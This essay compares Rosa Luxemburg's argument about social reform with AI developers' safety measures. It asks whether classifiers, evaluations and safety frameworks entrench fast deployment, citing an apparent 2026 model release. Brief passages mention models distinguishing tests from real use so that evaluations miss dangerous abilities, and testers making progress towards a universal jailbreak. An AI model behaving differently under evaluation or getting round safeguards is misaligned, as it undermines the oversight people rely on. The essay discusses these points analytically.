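# Do AI safety measures entrench fast deployment? Luxemburg's argument about reform applied to AI developers

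## The dispute over reform and the safety measures of AI developers

AI safety measures are the tests, filters, rules and published commitments that companies use to try to limit harm from their models. They matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models or models close to that level. The dispute over whether these measures restrain the companies or help them is a newer form of an old dispute about reform. In 1899 Rosa Luxemburg (1871–1919), a Polish-born Marxist in the German labour movement, argued that social reforms strengthen the capitalist order when a workers' party pursues them as a substitute for taking political power. The parallel claim about AI is that safety measures make fast deployment more acceptable and therefore harder to stop. Deployment means making a model available to the public, to selected customers or inside the company.

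A release from June 2026 shows the difficulty. In April, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. Models of this class are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic made wider access conditional on developing safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale and wrote that the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release".

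The safeguards that keep a customer from getting help with a cyberattack also allowed Anthropic to offer the model to everyone else. By the company's own account, they both restrained it and helped it. Anthropic wrote that misuse of Fable 5 could cause serious damage without the safeguards, and having them let the model class go from a restricted programme to the general public in about two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, though twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

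### Reform and revolution in Germany

Luxemburg's argument came out of a dispute within the German Social Democratic Party, then the largest party of its kind in the world. From 1878 the Anti-Socialist Law banned the party's associations, meetings and publications, although Social Democrats could still run as individuals and win seats in the national parliament, the Reichstag. The Reichstag could neither dismiss the government nor force legislation on it. Tudor and Tudor (1988), in *Marxism and Social Democracy*, describe the resulting worry that by taking part, Social Democrats might "simply help shore up the very system they were supposed to pull down".

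Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, told the party to take part in parliament anyway, as a temporary tactic, so that it could survive, grow and spread its principles until capitalism broke down and it could seize power. He said Social Democrats could work for better conditions and wider rights, but should resist any reform that might "strengthen the power of the government against the people". The party accordingly opposed the social insurance laws of the 1880s, with which Chancellor Otto von Bismarck hoped to win workers over to the state.

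If Bismarck meant social insurance to win voters away from the Social Democrats, he failed. The party won about 312,000 votes in 1881, before the first insurance law, and more than 1.4 million in 1890, more than any other party. Repression in the same years also drew workers together, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the insurance. Bismarck resigned in March 1890, and the Anti-Socialist Law lapsed that September.

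The party was now legal and large, and its voters expected results. Its 1891 programme combined a Marxist theory of history with a list of immediate demands. Eduard Bernstein, who had helped to draft the demands, came to doubt the theory. He had edited the party's newspaper in exile and worked closely with Engels, so his doubts carried weight. In articles from 1896 onwards, he argued that credit, cartels and better communications were making economic crises milder, that the middle classes were not disappearing, and that democracy was making the state answer to ordinary people. He thought the collapse of capitalism was too remote to guide policy, and that the party should drop its revolutionary strategy and continue its practical work for workers' rights and welfare. In January 1898 he wrote that the final goal of socialism was nothing to him and the movement everything.

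That sentence made him notorious, but it overstates his position. In a letter to the party's Stuttgart congress in October 1898, reprinted in his 1899 book *Evolutionary Socialism*, Bernstein flatly denied that he had given up the conquest of political power. He expected "greater security for lasting success" from a steady advance than from a crash. Elsewhere in the book he offered to abandon the sentence's wording so far as it implied that the movement needed no general aim. His practical proposals were modest: limits on working hours for farm labourers, support for consumer cooperatives, and municipal control of local monopolies. He wanted the party to present itself as what he thought it already was, "a democratic-socialist reform party".

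Luxemburg was 27 and had just moved to Germany when she answered Bernstein in the *Leipziger Volkszeitung*, a socialist newspaper, between 21 and 28 September 1898. The party leadership sided with his critics at Stuttgart a few days later. Luxemburg wrote a second series of articles in April 1899, after Bernstein's book had appeared, and the newspaper's publisher issued both series as a pamphlet, *Sozialreform oder Revolution*, with a foreword dated 18 April.

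Luxemburg supported reforms, which readers who know only the English title of her pamphlet often miss. On the first page of *Reform or Revolution*, she calls the struggle for reforms the party's means and the conquest of political power its aim. She accused Bernstein of turning the means into the aim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rosa Luxemburg* summarizes her argument, this meant he had chosen a different goal and not merely a slower way to reach the same one. She opposed reformism, the view that a series of reforms can replace a change in who holds power. A person can support every reform on Bernstein's list without being a reformist in this sense, just as a person can support every safeguard on Fable 5 without believing that safeguards are enough.

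### Four kinds of safety measure

The reforms that Bernstein and Luxemburg disagreed about were mostly laws and institutions, which an individual employer could not undo. AI developers mostly write their own safety measures and can usually rewrite them. How far this is true varies among evaluations, classifiers, usage policies and safety frameworks.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, which helps people judge its risk. For instance, Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to carry gene therapies. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at the task without any training for it, and Anthropic cited this result when it explained why Fable 5 would restrict most biology questions. Anthropic both chose the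 test and decided how to respond to the result.

Outsiders such as Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also run evaluations. The institute had a short period to test Fable 5 and made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Anthropic disclosed this in the launch announcement, so the finding informed the public without delaying the release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that evaluations could miss a dangerous ability before deployment, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

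A classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes the dangerous ones. If a Fable 5 customer asks for help exploiting a software flaw, a classifier should catch the request and pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the customer gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also catch harmless questions, but more than 95% of sessions in its early data involved no rerouting. The company controls the settings and has said it wants to narrow the classifiers as soon as it can. It already lifts the cybersecurity classifiers for approved cyber defenders through Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without those restrictions.

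A usage policy is the developer's set of rules on what customers may do with its models. A typical rule bans using a model to write malicious software. The rule works only if the developer notices breaches and acts on them. This is one reason Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, because some attacks show up only across many requests. The developer writes the policy, interprets it and can amend it. A customer who dislikes a change can go elsewhere, but the people whom a misused model might harm are usually not customers and do not have that option.

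A safety framework is a developer's published account of which risks trigger which safeguards and when it will hold a model back. For example, a company might promise to add stronger protections before release if tests cannot rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added protections in 2025 after tests could not rule this out. In most places a company can revise its framework as freely as it wrote it. But unlike a classifier setting, the framework is public, so outsiders can compare what a company does with what it promised, and a legislature can turn the promise into a legal duty.

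In late 2026 developers apply these measures to models released in quick succession. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview in April with Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and changed its safety interventions again with the September release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Developers also keep their strongest systems from the public. The less restricted Mythos 5.1, for example, went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Governments play some part (Anthropic says it consults the US government about widening access to Mythos 5), but most safeguards are still the companies' own. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write parts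 of it into law.

### Three questions about any safety measure

People who argue over whether safety work helps or hurts are often answering different questions: whether a measure works, whether it increases deployment, and whether it makes a stronger check less likely. The answers can differ, and each question requires a different kind of evidence.

Whether a measure works depends on the model and the people trying to misuse it. The published evidence for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers is fairly good, though it comes from the developer. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on offensive tasks, but the testers in that experiment were not trying to evade them. Other testers tried to do so in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner also found that the model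 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. A measure that fails even this kind of test may be safetywashing, the presentation of work as a safety gain when it brings little or none.

Whether a measure increases deployment depends on what the developer would have done without it. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept Fable 5 from the public, the classifiers made a mass release possible, and any harm that gets past them is attributable to them, as are the benefits of wider use. If Anthropic would have released the model anyway, perhaps because a rival was about to release something similar, the classifiers made the release safer without increasing its scale. The condition that Anthropic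 set in April favours the first reading, as does its explanation that it tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". However, a company's stated condition for release is weak evidence of how long it would have waited to meet that condition.

The question closest to Luxemburg's is whether a safety measure makes a stronger check less likely. A stronger check is a limit that the developer cannot lift alone, such as required approval before release, a moratorium or a ban. Entrenchment means making an arrangement harder to change or stop than it would otherwise have been. Testing a classifier cannot detect entrenchment, because any effect would occur among voters, legislators, rival companies and the developer's own staff. A measure could make a stronger check either less likely or more likely. After a smooth release, legislators may decide that they need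 not act. But a company that holds a model back for two months also shows that such a delay is possible, and legislators could then make the practice compulsory.

An evaluation that detects nothing could still reassure the public and so weaken the case for a stronger check. An excellent classifier could multiply deployment without any political effect. Luxemburg accepted that reforms improved workers' lives, so evidence that a safeguard prevents harm does not refute a claim like hers. A rise in deployment does not establish such a claim either, since a developer may release more models and remain just as easy to stop.

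## What Luxemburg argued about reforms

Luxemburg's pamphlet makes four claims about reform, which readers often conflate. She argues that labour laws regulate exploitation without threatening it; that reforms reinforce the legal and political order around capitalism; that a party which pursues reforms for their own sake drifts away from its aim; and that anyone who pursues reform instead of political power has chosen a different goal. The claim that reforms reinforce the order is closest to entrenchment, although a drifting party would also leave that order more secure. Bernstein answered all four claims, some better than others.

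### Labour laws and trade unions

In chapter III, Luxemburg mostly attacks Konrad Schmidt, an ally of Bernstein who had described in more detail how reform was supposed to lead to socialism. Schmidt expected unions and labour laws to take away the factory owner's rights one by one, until he was merely an administrator. Luxemburg thought Schmidt misunderstood both unions and labour laws.

Luxemburg argued that a union helps workers get the full market price for their labour. It cannot set that price, which depends on how much labour employers want, how many people need work and how productive the work is. She thought unions would do harm if they tried to go further. If they interfered in production methods, they would end up resisting new machines, and if they helped to fix output and prices, they would join their employers in a cartel against consumers.

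Bernstein called labour laws "social control", and therefore a piece of socialism. Luxemburg replied that the state passing them represented the owners, so society was not in control, and even the best of these laws contained no more socialism than a by-law on street lamps. She wrote that they were "not a threat to capitalist exploitation, but simply the regulation of exploitation". A legal limit on working hours, for example, can suit factory owners as a group, because it stops any one of them from wearing out the workforce they all rely on.

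Bernstein's best reply applies regardless of who passed the law. He wrote in *Evolutionary Socialism* that a legal limit on the working day forbids people to sell their freedom for more than a certain number of hours. He saw this as the same kind of rule as the ban on selling oneself into slavery, which all liberals accepted. He also thought that unions were already changing who made decisions inside a firm. An employer would hesitate to dismiss a member of a strong union without a reason the union recognised. The employer still owned the factory but had lost some freedom to act alone.

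Economists have since tested part of this dispute. In *Testing Marx*, Bartels, Kersting and Wolf (2025) used data on Prussian regions up to 1914 and found that capital accumulation raised both the owners' share of income and income inequality, as orthodox Marxists had predicted. But workers' bargaining power also grew, and Bartels and colleagues found in an earlier version of the study that strikes limited the rise in inequality. Unions therefore did more than secure the market wage, which favours Bernstein. Luxemburg was still right that none of this transferred ownership of any factory.

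### The wall between capitalism and socialism

At the end of chapter IV, Luxemburg writes that production was becoming more social as the state took a larger part in the economy, while property and the state were becoming more capitalist. She describes a wall of law and politics rising between capitalist and socialist society, and argues that social reforms and democracy "strengthened and consolidated" it. In her view, only the workers' conquest of political power could break it down.

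Most of the chapter is about tariffs and armies. Tariffs had once helped young industries grow, but by the 1890s, she argues, they mainly served cartels and landowners at everyone else's expense. Wars had once helped capitalism develop by unifying countries such as Germany and Italy. By the time she wrote, the great powers were all advanced capitalist states, and a war between them would be ruinous. Yet armaments still gave owners a profitable investment and a force to use against workers at home. In both cases the owners' interests no longer matched those of the wider economy, and the state had sided with the owners.

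Luxemburg also expected owners to abandon the democratic forms of parliament as soon as the population began to use them for its own ends. In chapter I, she had pointed to Saxony, which had recently revised its constitution to the disadvantage of working-class voters, and to "the complete stagnation of the reform movement in Germany".

All this supports the view that the German state favoured one class, but it does not show that reforms made the state worse, because tariffs and armies are not social reforms. The chapter contains no case in which a factory law or a wider franchise made capitalism harder to remove. Of Luxemburg's four claims, the one about entrenchment has the least evidence.

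Bernstein offered a counterexample in Germany's universal male suffrage. He wrote that it served Bismarck for a time, and in 1878 gave him the majority he needed for the Anti-Socialist Law. But it then let the socialists grow until the law failed and Bismarck was defeated. Bernstein called democracy "in principle the suppression of class government", though he admitted that classes remained. He expected workers, as they grew in number and knowledge, to use the vote to turn their representatives from masters into servants.

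Germany in 1899 was a poor place to test this because the Reichstag was weak and Prussia, by far the largest state, still elected its own parliament under rules that gave the votes of the wealthy much more weight. Luxemburg described the Germany of the time more accurately than Bernstein did, but he was forecasting where wider voting rights would lead.

### Reforms as an end in themselves

Luxemburg admits in chapter V that a party following Bernstein would at first act much as before, supporting unions, campaigning for reforms and pressing for democracy. But its reasons would be different, and she thinks they would gradually change its conduct. Once a party judges its work by immediate results, its refusal to compromise over power becomes an obstacle to deals. The party starts to trade support for concessions. The concessions turn out to be small, and its supporters become disillusioned.

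Schmidt thought this worry was misplaced. He argued that workers who win one reform will want more and keep demanding reforms until they reach socialism. Luxemburg agreed that they would want more, but she denied that an unbroken series of ever larger reforms was possible and expected it to break off early.

The same chapter gives her main reason for supporting reforms. Union and parliamentary struggles organise workers as a class and teach them, among other things, that such struggles cannot change society fundamentally and that workers will have to take power. A campaign could therefore be worth fighting even if it won very little. But success might teach the opposite lesson, because workers who see a reform deliver what it promised can reasonably conclude that reform works. She avoids this problem by assuming that reforms under capitalism offer only "an empty promise", which is the point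 Bernstein disputed.

Bernstein did not regard deal-making as a fault either. He called democracy "the high school of compromise" because its parties learn how much power they have and attempt only what they can reasonably hope to achieve.

The party had already tried political trading. In the mid-1880s, 19 of its 24 deputies wanted to support a government subsidy for steamship lines, as Felix Kersting recounts in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (2025). The subsidy served a colonial policy that the party rejected, but it meant work for shipyards, where unemployment was high. The quarrel threatened to split the party, which eventually offered its votes in return for amendments. The other parties refused the amendments.

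The episode fits Luxemburg's description quite well, but it happened about a decade before Bernstein published his doubts, when he was still an orthodox Marxist editing the party's newspaper. So a party can evidently start to make such trades without a reformist theory.

### A different goal

In chapter VIII, part of her reply to Bernstein's book, Luxemburg argued that reforms could remove abuses within wage labour but could not repeal wage labour itself, because no law had created it. Feudal law set out what serfs owed, including labour services, an inheritance tax and the lord's claim to their best cattle, so a ruler could abolish these privileges one at a time. Under capitalism, no law orders workers to work for a factory owner. They do so because they own no means of production, and economic forces set their wages. Luxemburg concluded that a party relying on reform alone had settled for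 a milder capitalism.

This argument understates the role of law. Courts and police enforce factory owners' property rights, and legislation defines what a company is and what a contract may contain. A parliament could change any of these laws. Luxemburg could answer that a parliament in a class state never would, but her argument would then rest on her view of the state rather than on the nature of wages.

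Bernstein had already told the Stuttgart congress that he still wanted political power. He thought the dispute was about whether socialists should expect a social cataclysm or could advance without one. If so, his and Luxemburg's goals were closer than she acknowledged, though they would still have disagreed about what workers should do once they controlled a government.

He also challenged her view of democracy. If democracy sharpens the conflicts of capitalism, he said, then Social Democrats who want an easier task should try to stop both democracy and social reform. Luxemburg answered that by this reasoning they should try to stop capitalism too, since it had put all the obstacles in their way. But capitalism also provided the only means of reaching socialism, and she thought the same of democracy. It gave workers voting rights and self-government to use as levers, and fighting for it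 made them aware of their interests. She argued that democracy made the conquest of power "both necessary and possible".

Even here, Luxemburg criticizes reformism but does not advise workers to refuse reforms. Vance (2017), in *Luxemburg's Dilemmas*, reads her the same way and applies the point to the American campaign for a $15 minimum wage. Winning it would improve workers' lives, and the campaign would give many of them their first experience of political action. Vance still considers such a reform only potentially revolutionary, because whether it leads to revolution depends on what people do next. Vance recommends "reforms for non-reformist purposes", a phrase close to "non-reformist reform", which the philosopher André Gorz coined in the 1960s.

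### What her case depends on

Luxemburg assumed that capitalism's crises would get worse, that the state served one class, and that the working class could take power.

Luxemburg thought capitalism could not do without crises. In chapter V, she argues that firms keep producing more than the market can absorb. A crisis then destroys part of the value of their capital, which makes the means of production cheaper, restores profits and allows production to expand again. Bernstein thought credit and cartels made crises milder, but she thought they made them worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she reasoned that credit encourages speculation and then fails at the first sign of stagnation. A cartel can raise profits at home only by selling its surplus more cheaply abroad, where competition becomes fiercer. She treated the matter as all or nothing, arguing that if Bernstein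 was right about where capitalism was heading, socialism was a utopia.

Bernstein replied with statistics. In a passage reprinted in the textbook *Ways of the World with Sources*, he points out that growing wealth had brought more capitalists of every size, and that industry was concentrating at very different rates in different branches. Bartels and colleagues find that capital accumulation in Prussia did not lead to further concentration, which supports him on this point. The depression of the 1930s counts against his view that crises were becoming milder. It was worse than anything he had led his readers to expect, but capitalism survived it.

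Luxemburg's argument also relied on worsening conditions to push workers towards socialism, much as some people now expect an AI accident to push governments towards stricter rules. The German evidence suggests that hardship was not enough. According to Bartels and colleagues, rising inequality did not directly win the socialists votes, but union activity did. This counts against her theory of crises but supports her view that everyday struggles organise people.

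Most of the argument in chapters III and IV depends on her assumption about the state, which may be partly true. If a state usually favours owners but sometimes yields to voters, some reforms will protect the existing order and others will weaken it, and we can only tell which by looking at each law. Luxemburg concedes a little of this when she says that labour laws serve society in general as well as the owners. But she argues that this harmony lasts only up to a certain stage of capitalist development, and she believed it had already begun to break down.

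Luxemburg's confidence that workers could take power is hard to test. Bernstein warned that they might take it too early. She answered that early attempts were unavoidable, because they would probably fail but the struggle would give workers the political maturity to succeed later. Since every defeat then counts as preparation, no number of defeats could show that she was wrong.

Her account of political trading depends least on these assumptions, because any organisation that relies on concessions may lose interest in its larger aim, whatever happens to the economy. Her claim that reformists choose a different goal is weakened most without them, because if workers have no way to take power, a party loses little by giving up the attempt.

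### Bismarck's insurance laws

Bismarck's insurance laws are an unusually direct test because he was open about hoping to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed". Parliament passed health insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. The health scheme paid sick workers at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks and covered doctors and medicine. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions and employers paid the rest.

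Kersting estimates how the health scheme affected the socialist vote in Prussia. About 35% of blue-collar workers already had insurance through a firm, a craft fund or a miners' guild, so the law changed little for them. Kersting compared constituencies where many workers gained cover for the first time with constituencies where few did, across seven elections from 1874 to 1890, controlling for the size of the blue-collar population. Before the law, trends in the socialist vote did not diverge between the two groups. Afterwards, the socialists did better where more people were newly insured. A constituency one standard deviation higher in newly insured workers gave them about 1.6 percentage points more in 1884, when their average gain was only about 2 points. The parties that backed Bismarck tended to lose votes in the same places.

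If Bismarck wanted fewer socialist votes, the scheme had the opposite effect. The comparison cannot detect any effect that the law had everywhere at once, so it doesn't show how the party would have done without the law. The insurance started only after the 1884 election, so voters were not yet responding to benefits they had received. Kersting argues that they voted for the socialists because they gave them credit for social reform. Bismarck helped the socialists by telling parliament that even the modest progress so far would not exist without Social Democracy, and they often quoted him in their campaigns.

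The party went on growing after Bismarck had gone. The Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (2012), Germany's federal agency for civic education, gives these results for the Social Democrats in *Ergebnisse der Reichstagswahlen von 1871 – 1912*:

| Election | Share of votes | Seats (of 397) |
|---|---|---|
| 1884 | 9.7% | 24 |
| 1887 | 10.1% | 11 |
| 1890 | 19.8% | 35 |
| 1893 | 23.3% | 44 |
| 1898 | 27.2% | 56 |
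| 1903 | 31.7% | 81 |
| 1907 | 28.9% | 43 |
| 1912 | 34.8% | 110 |

These totals cannot show why the party grew, since the industrial workforce was expanding and the party was legal again from 1890.

Luxemburg, however, worried about what a party becomes, which votes do not measure. Kersting finds suggestive evidence that the socialists turned towards reform after 1883. Their deputies became more pragmatic, as the steamship affair showed. If radicals had been winning the new votes, the law should have helped the party most in places where people subscribed to the *Sozialdemokrat*, the illegal newspaper that Bernstein edited, but it did not. The party's programmes moved in the other direction. Marx had refused to endorse the 1875 programme, as Tudor and Tudor record, but the 1891 programme adopted his theory of history.

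Bismarck meant to use the law against the socialists, but it gave them something to organise when their party could not legally hold its own meetings, which fits Luxemburg's case for reforms particularly well. The law allowed workers to join mutual funds instead of the other local schemes, and the socialists held more than 1,000 events to persuade them to do so. Members had to pay more because employers contributed nothing to these funds, but roughly 800,000 workers joined in 1885 alone, almost a fifth of everyone insured.

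### The war and the republic

In August 1914 the party's deputies voted for war credits, the loans that paid for Germany's part in the First World War. According to Kersting, the historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler sees the party's support for the war as one sign that social insurance had tied workers to the state, as Bismarck had intended three decades earlier.

Luxemburg complained for years about the kind of drift she predicted in chapter V. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she criticised the party's leaders for failing to condemn German expansion in Morocco for fear of losing seats. Those she criticised included Karl Kautsky, who had been one of Bernstein's main opponents. The party had also rejected Bernstein's theory at Stuttgart and kept its revolutionary programme, so if it drifted anyway, the programme did little to prevent it.

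The war did not divide the party along the same lines as the 1899 dispute. Vance points out that Luxemburg and Bernstein were both on the anti-war side when the party split. Bernstein voted for the first war credits with the rest of the deputies but turned against the war the following year. Reforms are also only one possible cause of the vote. Many Germans feared a Russian invasion, and French socialists supported their own government's war even though France had nothing like Bismarck's insurance system.

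The end of the war is better evidence about the party's goal. The old order collapsed in November 1918, as Engels had told the party it would, and the Kaiser abdicated. The Social Democrats used the opportunity to establish a parliamentary republic with their leader, Friedrich Ebert, as chancellor, while Luxemburg's group wanted workers' and soldiers' councils to take over. This supports her claim that the party had come to want something different from socialism as she understood it. But a democratic republic was also a much larger change than any factory law, and Bernstein could fairly have counted it as a success.

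Even then Luxemburg did not reject parliament. At the founding congress of the German Communist Party, she argued for taking part in the elections to the new National Assembly, but the delegates outvoted her. She did not think Germans were ready for a socialist revolution. When an uprising broke out in Berlin in January 1919, the Social Democratic government crushed it with the help of the Freikorps, far-right paramilitary groups. Luxemburg was captured and murdered on 15 January.

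### The later welfare states

Western European states later went much further than Bismarck, but as Luxemburg expected, none of them replaced capitalism through reform. Paul Mattick, a German-born American Marxist, offers an explanation in *Reform or Revolution* (1983). He argues that living standards could rise as capitalism expanded. Pressure from workers even helped capitalism, because employers responded with better technology and more efficient organisation. The labour movement also grew, and acquired officials whose positions depended on its survival. Its success, Mattick writes, "strengthened the capitalist adversary and weakened the oppositional inclinations of the proletariat". In his account, radical speeches gave ordinary reform work a socialist label but changed nothing.

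Mattick supplies a mechanism that chapter IV lacks and that differs from the one in chapter V. Luxemburg expected reforms to disappoint people, whereas in Mattick's account people lose the wish to fight because reforms have improved their lives. Mattick's account is more plausible for countries where living standards rose for decades. The outcome he describes is also harder to object to on the workers' behalf, because they received something of value. Kersting cites research showing that even Bismarck's modest health scheme lengthened workers' lives.

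However, Mattick's own comparison with Britain and the United States makes the role of reforms less certain. He says workers there confined themselves to wages and conditions because capitalism was already established and uncontested. Opposition can evidently be weak without reforms like Bismarck's social insurance, and economic growth may explain more of the change than legislation does.

Governments sometimes do get the credit for a reform. In 1957 Konrad Adenauer's government tied West German pensions to economic growth, and at the next election his Christian Democrats won an absolute majority of the vote for the only time in their history. We can't tell from one election how much the pensions contributed, but the contrast with 1884 suggests that a reform can help or hurt the government that grants it, depending on whom voters credit for it.

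Nobody can observe what workers would have done without the welfare state. Russian workers had few legal reforms and made a revolution, but they did so during a disastrous war. In western Europe, growth and reform mostly happened at the same time, which makes it very hard to tell whether labour movements had lost the will to fight or had got much of what they wanted.

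## The argument restated for AI safety

Of Luxemburg's four claims, the one that critics of AI companies most often echo is the one she supported least, that reforms reinforce the order they soften. Applied to a frontier developer, it has four premises and a conclusion:

- P1: A safety measure reduces a harm, or the fear of a harm, that limits deployment.
- P2: The developer uses this relief to deploy more, or sooner.
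- P3: The measure leaves the gravest hazards as they were, and leaves the developer with the power to decide.
- P4: A stronger check was attainable, and the measure makes it less likely.
- Conclusion: The measure entrenches fast deployment.

The release of Claude Fable 5 fits P1 to P3 fairly well. The classifiers reduced the risk of misuse that had held the model class back, and Anthropic then put the model on general sale. The classifiers screen what customers ask for, so they do little about a model that acts against Anthropic's wishes while working inside the company. They also do not change who decides when to release the next model. We cannot tell from the release alone whether P4 is true. We would also need to know whether a law requiring approval was within reach, and whether the safeguards made legislators less interested in it.

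The argument applies most strongly to measures that work. A classifier that stops nearly every cyberattack removes more of the reason for holding a model back than one that stops half of them, so evidence that a safeguard works may support P1. P1 includes fear as well as harm because developers also hold models back to avoid lawsuits, bad press and distrustful customers, all of which depend on what people believe.

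### What the premises establish

Suppose P1 to P3 are all true of some classifier. Each conversation with the model is then less likely to help an attacker, but there are more conversations. The number of attacks could rise or fall, depending on how much safer each conversation becomes and how many more conversations there are. The hazards the classifier does not address probably grow, because more people depend on the model and the extra revenue pays for a stronger one. Total risk may therefore rise, or it may fall if the classifier prevents enough harm to outweigh this growth.

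Even if risk were certain to rise, that would not amount to entrenchment. Suppose a developer doubles its deployment after adding a classifier, and a legislature then votes on a bill requiring approval before release. If the bill gets as many votes as it would have without the classifier, AI is more widespread but just as easy to stop, and only P4 rules out this outcome.

P4 could come true in several ways. Voters might worry less. Businesses that have built products on the model might lobby against any pause, in which case the extra deployment would itself make the stronger check less likely. A safeguard that prevents small accidents might also prevent the warning shot that would have moved a government to act. Each is plausible, but none follows automatically from a rise in deployment.

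P4 also requires that the stronger check was attainable. Suppose the safeguards cut a moratorium's chance of passing from 2% to 1%. If the moratorium would have prevented a catastrophe, that reduction could still outweigh the harm that the safeguards prevent in the meantime, but we would have to compare the two. If the moratorium had no chance of passing, the safeguards could not have made it less likely. People who make the argument therefore need evidence about politics as well as evidence that AI is dangerous.

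Someone can accept all four premises and still want the safety measure. The advice "do not do safety work" also requires the premise that refusing the work would leave people better off overall. For that to be true, the lost chance of a stronger check would have to matter more than the harm the measure prevents. Refusal would also have to restore that chance, but the developer might hire someone else or release the model with weaker safeguards.

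Luxemburg refused to tell socialists to give up working for reforms, largely because that work organised workers. This reason applies less to AI safety work. A campaign for a factory law brought workers into meetings, but a few engineers can adjust a classifier without involving anyone outside the company.

Luxemburg also thought a reform's historical role depended on whom it strengthened. In chapter VIII, she writes that legal reforms strengthened the rising bourgeoisie until it could seize political power. A classifier mostly strengthens the company that owns it. A published safety framework is more promising because outsiders can use it too.

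### Where the analogy strains

The parts of the AI argument correspond to Luxemburg's roughly as follows:

| Part | Germany in 1899 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Capitalism, in which owners control production | Fast deployment, in which developers decide what to release |
| Reform | Labour laws, union gains and wider democracy | Evaluations, classifiers, usage policies and safety frameworks |
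| Stronger check | The workers' conquest of political power | Required approval before release, a moratorium or a ban |
| Agent of change | The organised working class | Possibly voters, legislators or safety staff |

A moratorium on AI releases would be a much smaller change than a revolution, and Luxemburg would probably have called it a reform. It would leave the companies with the same owners, and a parliament could pass it as it would a factory law. Luxemburg argued that in every historical period people work for reforms only within the form of society that the last revolution created, and a moratorium would fit within capitalism quite easily.

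This makes P4 more plausible in one respect, since a moratorium should be easier to attain than socialism. But it weakens the charge that people who work on safeguards have chosen a different goal. Luxemburg thought no law could repeal wage labour, but a law can forbid the release of a model. Someone who improves classifiers this year and campaigns for required approval next year may be pursuing a single goal.

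It is harder to say who would bring about the change. The German Social Democrats had a mass following and spoke for people with a direct stake in the outcome. "It is their skin that is being brought to market," Luxemburg wrote of the workers. She wanted them to learn the theory themselves, and warned that the party could go astray while that knowledge remained the privilege of a handful of academics. The debate about AI safety is still mostly among specialists. AI could harm almost anyone, but no party or union represents so broad a group. Some writers hope that mass job losses will bring labour movements into the dispute, but those movements would have their own demands and might not give priority to limits on dangerous models.

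Safety staff know more about the models than most outsiders, but they work for the companies that a stronger check would restrain. Richard Ngo (2026), who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes the effect of this dependence in *What just happened?* He recalls that he once downvoted an online post questioning the safety community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He now regards this as sycophancy.

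Other staff need no pressure, because they want the company to succeed. They believe a careful developer at the front of the field is safer than a careless one. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that lists jobs at frontier developers, has defended this view. For people who hold it, wide deployment of a well-protected model is one of the benefits of safety work. Luxemburg accused reformists of abandoning a goal they still professed, an accusation that does not apply to staff who never wanted a stronger check.

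German socialists could claim credit for social insurance, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic can claim credit for Fable 5's classifiers. If voters reward whoever they think is responsible for a reform, voluntary safeguards should win AI companies more support than social insurance won Bismarck.

### The case against safety work inside the companies

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, argues that technical safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably do more harm than good. He begins with these companies' dependence on staff, customers, investors and tolerant regulators. DeepMind, for example, lost $649 million in 2019 and survived because Google could cover the loss.

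The people a company depends on can act only on how safe they think it is. Ellen calls this perceived safety, and thinks safety teams raise it a great deal. He thinks they raise actual safety very little, because no general method can keep up with models that companies design for every purpose and every user. Engineers make cars, medical devices and even kitchen appliances safe by first narrowing what each product is for. Ellen would welcome safety staff who did the same for AI, but he doubts the companies' leaders would let them. He believes outside restrictions on the companies would work, but that fewer people will press for them if a company seems safe.

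Ellen's argument requires more pessimism than P1 to P4 do. Someone who thinks classifiers prevent many cyberattacks must reject his view of actual safety, but could still accept that the classifiers entrench fast deployment. A company can make its system safe locally, for the people using it, and Ellen comes closer to the general argument when he says that it can do so while the wider danger grows.

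One critic agreed that Ellen's conclusion would follow if safety teams affected perceived safety much more than actual safety, but doubted that they do. Methods for controlling AI might fail on arbitrarily powerful systems but still work long enough to get important safety research out of weaker ones. A team that monitors dangerous abilities might also lower perceived safety by reporting what it finds. Ellen replied that such a team is good marketing, because it suggests the company's models are powerful enough to need watching. He is probably right if the team's warnings never delay a release.

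The critic's best point was that investors and regulators can hardly tell a strong safety team from a mediocre one. If so, a talented researcher who declines to join lowers actual safety but barely changes perceived safety. Ellen called this a fair argument. It supports an individual's decision to join a team but does not settle whether outsiders should be reassured by the team's existence.

Ellen answers the problem of replacement with collective action. He argues that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would notice that something was wrong and might start to restrict the companies. 80,000 Hours disagrees and thinks such a job can be the best career step for some people.

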